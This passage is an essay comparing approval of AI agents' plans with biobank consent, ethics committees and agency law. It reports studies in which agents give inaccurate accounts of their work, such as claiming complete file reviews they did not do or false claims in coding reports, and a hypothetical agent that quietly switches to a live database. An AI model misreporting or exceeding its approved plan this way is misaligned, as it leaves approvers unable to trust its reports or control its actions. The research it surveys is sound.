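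Some redaction is reasonable, because a full account of how to get past a check would help attackers. But readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. Assessors could state how much the company removed and whether they agreed with its reasons. A delay is harder to justify when users are relying on the faulty check in the meantime, unless the company needs the time to fix it.

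The agreed scope of a review may matter more than who conducts it or how much access they have. UK Biobank's committee had outside members and an independent expert, but its terms of reference kept it from counting the other leaks. An AI assessor with excellent access could leave out just as much if the agreement covered how a company's models behave in its own offices but not the classifier that decides what an agent may do on a customer's computer.

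## Where approving an AI's plan differs from donating a sample

The UK Biobank donors whose records appeared for sale had mostly accepted a risk to themselves. When the owner of the booking firm approves a plan to pay refunds, he puts 800 customers' names and money at risk, and nobody asks the customers. He also relies on the agent that wrote the plan to explain it, and a bad step could do far more damage than most donors risk. If these differences matter enough, the biobank debate may be a poor guide to what his approval can do.

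### Permission for oneself and for other people

Donors and owners can waive only their own claims by consenting. But not everything that affects other people needs their permission. A woman who tells her friends that she has Huntington's disease, which runs in families, also reveals that her brother may have it. He may wish she had kept quiet, but he can't forbid her to mention her own diagnosis. Similarly, a firm can change its opening hours without asking its customers. The owner needs permission, or some other good justification, when a step affects something that other people have a claim over, such as their files, money or private information.

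Biobanks face this limit with donors' genetic relatives. If the woman gives blood, her consent lets researchers study her sample, but it doesn't waive any claim her brother has to keep his risk of disease private. Biobanks don't usually ask relatives, and giving every relative a veto would stop most genetic research. They protect relatives mainly by withholding donors' names and forbidding researchers to identify anyone. The brother hasn't agreed to anything, so if it is acceptable to expose him to the remaining privacy risk, that must be because the risk is small and the research is useful.

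Some researchers deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease, and a volunteer could pass it on. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* reports an argument that researchers should first get consent from the people at risk. Researchers can avoid needing that consent by isolating volunteers while they are contagious, which cuts the risk to others to near zero. Someone approving an AI agent's plan has much the same choice between asking the people at risk and reducing the risk. The owner can ask a colleague before the agent touches her files. He can't easily ask 800 customers, but he can have the agent replace their names with booking numbers.

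The rules for medical research offer limited help with risks to outsiders. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* reports that United States standards set no specific limit on the risks a study may impose on people outside it, and don't require their consent. Sensors worn by participants can also record bystanders, and *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* warns that review boards may not consider these people's rights because they don't meet the definition of a human subject. Some writers question whether boards should address risks to outsiders at all. Others reply, as *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* reports, that researchers should avoid harming anyone. The reply seems right, since bystanders can be harmed whether or not they meet the legal definition.

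AI agents constantly raise this problem because ordinary accounts are full of other people's information. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) studies an agent that people connect to their own messages and email. It uses the term "asymmetric consent" for cases where one person switches on a system that affects many others. For example, an employee might connect a shared Slack workspace, and the agent could then combine colleagues' comments and schedules without their knowledge. The employee is allowed to read all of those messages, but his colleagues never agreed to have software compile them.

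*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders. If consent is a waiver, only the bystander's own consent is enough. When nobody can get that consent, the approver has to justify the action another way.

### Whether the approver is more like an ethics committee

A person who approves an AI's plan often decides whether the AI may expose other people to a risk. Members of a research ethics committee make the same kind of decision about researchers, and they don't donate samples themselves. D'Abramo and colleagues note that broad consent gives such committees more of the responsibility. The committee's approval doesn't replace the donor's consent, and a study normally needs both.

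Before a study can begin, United States rules require its risks to participants to be as low as possible and reasonable in relation to the benefits. *Environmental Health Research and the Observer's Dilemma* explains that researchers must also disclose the risks they can reasonably foresee. The rules are stricter for people who can't consent for themselves. Under guidelines set out in *What do international ethics guidelines say*, a legal representative must authorize the research in writing, and researchers must respect any objection from the patient. If the study isn't meant to treat the patient, the risk must be minimal, and the hope of greater benefits can't justify raising it.

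An owner who answers a permission prompt is in effect saying whether he wants the agent to do something. A committee would ask what could happen to the customers, whether there is a safer way to pay them, and whether the remaining risk is worth taking. If approvers should answer the committee's questions when other people are at risk, several things follow.

Reviewers need to know enough to judge what they are asked to approve. A committee can call in a statistician, but the owner has nobody on hand to tell him whether a safer database command exists. He should get help from someone who knows, or approve only steps whose effects on other people he understands.

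Reviewers also need independence, and the comparison is weakest here. United States rules bar committee members from reviewing a study in which they have a conflicting interest. The owner set the agent's task and wants the backlog cleared, so he resembles a lead researcher who votes on his own study. Someone else should approve any step that could seriously harm people outside the firm. A sole trader has no one else to ask, so an outside party would have to set limits, such as a bank that caps the agent's daily payments.

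Committees in the United States must give written reasons when they reject a study. For AI agents, reasons are more useful when a plan is approved, because a logged click doesn't show what the approver considered. One sentence would be enough, such as "I checked that the list goes only to our accountant." It would also show what the approver had been told, which would make it harder to turn them into a moral crumple zone. Approvers shouldn't have to give a reason for every run of the test suite.

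Finally, approvers should be answerable to the people affected. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found 30 cases in its material where effects on third parties were clearly visible, but those third parties rarely got notice, standing to object, a reference number for the action or a way to challenge it. The owner could put a reference number in each refund email so that a customer who received the wrong amount could ask a person to correct it.

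Even an approver who met all these conditions would lack the acceptance that many committees have from the people they decide for. D'Abramo and colleagues report that in a Swedish survey of 930 biobank participants, 85.9% accepted that regional ethics committees could decide for them about the use of their blood. A customer who books a room presumably expects the firm to handle her refund, but she hasn't accepted that its owner may decide whether an AI agent sends her details to a stranger.

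### Delegated authority in the law of agency

Agency law has long covered people who act for others, such as an estate agent who sells a house. The person who acts is called the agent, and the person they act for is called the principal. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses agency law as a source of principles for thinking about AI. He doesn't argue that it already applies to AI, since the law requires an agent to be a person or an organization.

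An agent's authority covers what the principal instructs and any acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's aims. Instructions are never complete, so the agent must interpret them as the principal would reasonably want and must sometimes ask. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website but doesn't say which site to use, what to sell or which customers to target.

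The agent's authority is also narrower than its abilities. An agent that has the password to the payment system is authorized to use it only for payments that serve the owner's purpose.

The agent must also make a reasonable effort to tell the principal any facts it knows or should know that are material to its duties or that it knows the principal would want. This duty is stricter than Millum and Bromwich's duty to disclose, which covers only what the researcher actually knows. An agent that never checked which programs read the database column would breach this duty, even though it had hidden nothing.

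Kolt points out that nobody can yet reliably establish what an AI system knows. It may be easier to settle what the system should know, by asking what a competent programmer would have checked.

Human agents can generally pass work to a subagent only if the principal seems to agree, or in an emergency when they can't reach the principal. An AI agent should likewise get the owner's permission before giving a customer list to another agent, because the owner may otherwise lose control of the list. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that if a user withdraws permission partway through, a second agent may carry on anyway.

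Delegating a task doesn't remove the claims of people the task harms. A principal is liable for wrongful conduct they authorized or later ratified, and for harm caused by their own negligence in choosing or supervising the agent. But negligence covers only foreseeable harm, so an owner who couldn't have known that renaming a column would break a partner firm's invoices might owe that firm nothing.

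Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents, because their behaviour is hard to predict. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable also depends on how precisely someone has to foresee it. The owner may have had no idea about the invoices, but anyone who gives an agent write access to a live database can foresee that it might damage the data. Kolt also quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that if liability depends on control, people could escape it by not controlling their AI systems. Kolt suggests looking instead at who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to put it right, which would often point to the developer rather than a small firm that approved the plan.

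### A description written by the system that wants approval

Donors learn about a study from people, while the owner usually learns about a plan from the AI agent that proposes it. Passi and Singh explain that the plan may be a poor guide to what happens, because a model turns the user's goal into a plan and the agent often revises that plan while carrying it out. They call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap".

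Suppose the owner wants customers to get all their money back. The agent's plan refunds the room price but leaves out the booking fee, so it differs from the owner's goal before the owner sees it. The plan also includes running tests on a copy of the database, but the copy won't load, so the agent uses the live one. The owner could have caught the missing fee by reading the plan carefully, but not the switch to the live database.

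Passi and Singh say that users who delegate in this way let the agent use its own discretion as well as act for them. An agent that picks one fly to represent the whole group has made a scientific judgement that nobody asked it to make.

Ordinary software can narrow the gap by enforcing parts of the plan. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an automated laboratory where an agent can't start a set of experiments until a person approves a card. The card lists the samples the agent may touch, the number of injections, the method and the objective. After approval, software checks every submission against the approved terms. But the agent writes the objective based on the operator's message, and if it misunderstands the message, it could run the wrong experiment without breaking any limit. Quoting the original message on the card, as Hossain and colleagues' ledger does with the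 user's restriction, would help the operator notice the mistake.

Developers can't fully rely on an agent's stated reasoning, because models don't always describe their reasoning accurately. Researchers often test this by putting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models, which mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where they followed it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning models generally described their reasoning more accurately than earlier models did, though still not perfectly.

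Training can improve these self-descriptions. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models learned a behaviour well before they could describe it faithfully, but that faithful descriptions eventually emerged without any training aimed at them. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models trained to explain themselves kept track of later changes in their own behaviour, even though the explanations they trained on stayed the same. These results are encouraging, but an approver mostly needs a true account of what the agent has checked and done.

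AI agents' accounts of their own work are often wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files in which they had hidden defects. They counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unread, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. About 55% of all runs thus ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

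Agents read more when they were required to use subagents. But among the reviews that still had gaps, 83% to 100% were misleading, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues built the scenarios to demand unusually thorough reading, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work. The models they tested, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, also have successors.

Results from everyday sessions are somewhat better, but not reassuring. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session, an agent said it had made sure that some missing database tables would exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's code for creating the tables discarded every instruction because each one began with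 a comment.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' plans, actions and final reports across thousands of sessions from the same collection. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. That isn't necessarily a fault, because readers don't need to know every file an agent opened. But the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what it had done. Comparing the report with the approved plan may therefore help least when something has gone wrong. The analysis sorted all actions into only six types, so it can't show which details the reports got wrong.

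These three studies are about reports written after the work, but plans contain reports too. For example, "No other program reads this column" is a claim about something the agent should already have checked.

A researcher who writes a consent form also wants donors to agree, and may describe the study too favourably. But an ethics committee normally reads the form before any donor does, and a researcher who lies can lose their job and expose their university to a lawsuit. These threats don't always work, as the Havasupai found, but they give researchers some reason to be honest. Kolt doubts that fines or disgrace would deter an AI system that values neither money nor its reputation.

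An agent leaves a far more complete record than a researcher does. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares the claims in an agent's report with its log. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Developers could run such a check on a plan's claims about the present before the approver sees them. They can't check a promise about the future this way, but they can often enforce it, for instance by denying the agent access to the live database until the tests pass.

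### When the possible harm is severe

Much of the case for letting donors consent with little understanding rests on low risk. D'Abramo and colleagues describe one argument for broad consent, that the risks are small compared with the benefits. Beskow's experts also gave low risk as one reason for a modest standard of understanding. The risk is not low when an AI agent could erase a firm's only customer database or send money that nobody can recover.

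The approver needs to understand more when more is at stake, as a simple calculation shows. If approving a step brings a benefit B but might cause a loss L, it is roughly worth approving when the chance of the loss is below

p = B / L

Suppose a step saves the owner £200 of work. With a good backup, the worst outcome is a £2,000 repair, so he should approve if the chance of it is below 10%. Without a backup, he could lose £200,000, so the chance must be below 0.1%. Someone who knows little about databases may reasonably judge that a step will fail less than one time in ten, but he can't tell a risk of 1 in 500 from a risk of 1 in 2,000. The backup therefore reduces the possible damage and also leaves him with a decision he is able to make.

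This calculation assumes that the owner bears the loss. If his customers bear it, he isn't entitled to risk their money to save himself an afternoon. The rule for patients who can't consent suggests keeping the customers' risk minimal. That would be too strict for business in general, since even an honest refund can go missing and customers benefit from getting refunds, but it seems about right for severe harm.

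Part of the biobank argument still applies to AI plans. Protection by others can make up for what the approver doesn't understand, if it works before the agent acts. A standard can also be too demanding if it blocks things worth doing. If an attacker is spreading through a hospital's network, waiting for someone who fully understands the proposed shutdown could be worse than approving it without full understanding.

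The argument from convenience mostly doesn't apply to AI agents. Biobanks can't easily go back to every donor for every study, but agents take few actions that are obviously irreversible. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%), or about one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as deleting whole folders. The pattern includes some harmless deletions and misses emails and payments, so the true number could be quite different. Even at ten times that rate, a developer would face only about two such decisions per session, few enough for each to be explained properly.

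### Users who act on their own files and accounts

The comparison with biobanks still holds when the approver is the only person at risk. Someone who asks an agent to sort his holiday photos may lose them, but they belong to him. Like a donor, he can accept a risk he can't describe in detail, as long as he has a rough idea of the worst case.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) frames the issue as whether users who can do something by hand may have a machine do it for them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that they may, since a user who delegates is exercising her own authority. The agent must stay within what she authorized and any limits that would apply to her. A website might object that it can stop customers from lending their accounts to friends. The reply is that a friend might otherwise have become a paying customer, whereas an agent gains nothing for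 itself from the visit.

This is a good argument, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. An inbox belongs to one person but, like the shared workspace, it contains a lot of other people's information. The argument is most convincing for things like the photos or a programmer's private project.

Even there, the user depends on an accurate description. If the agent writes in its plan that it has already copied the photos to another disk, but it hasn't, the user has agreed to a much smaller risk than the one he is taking.
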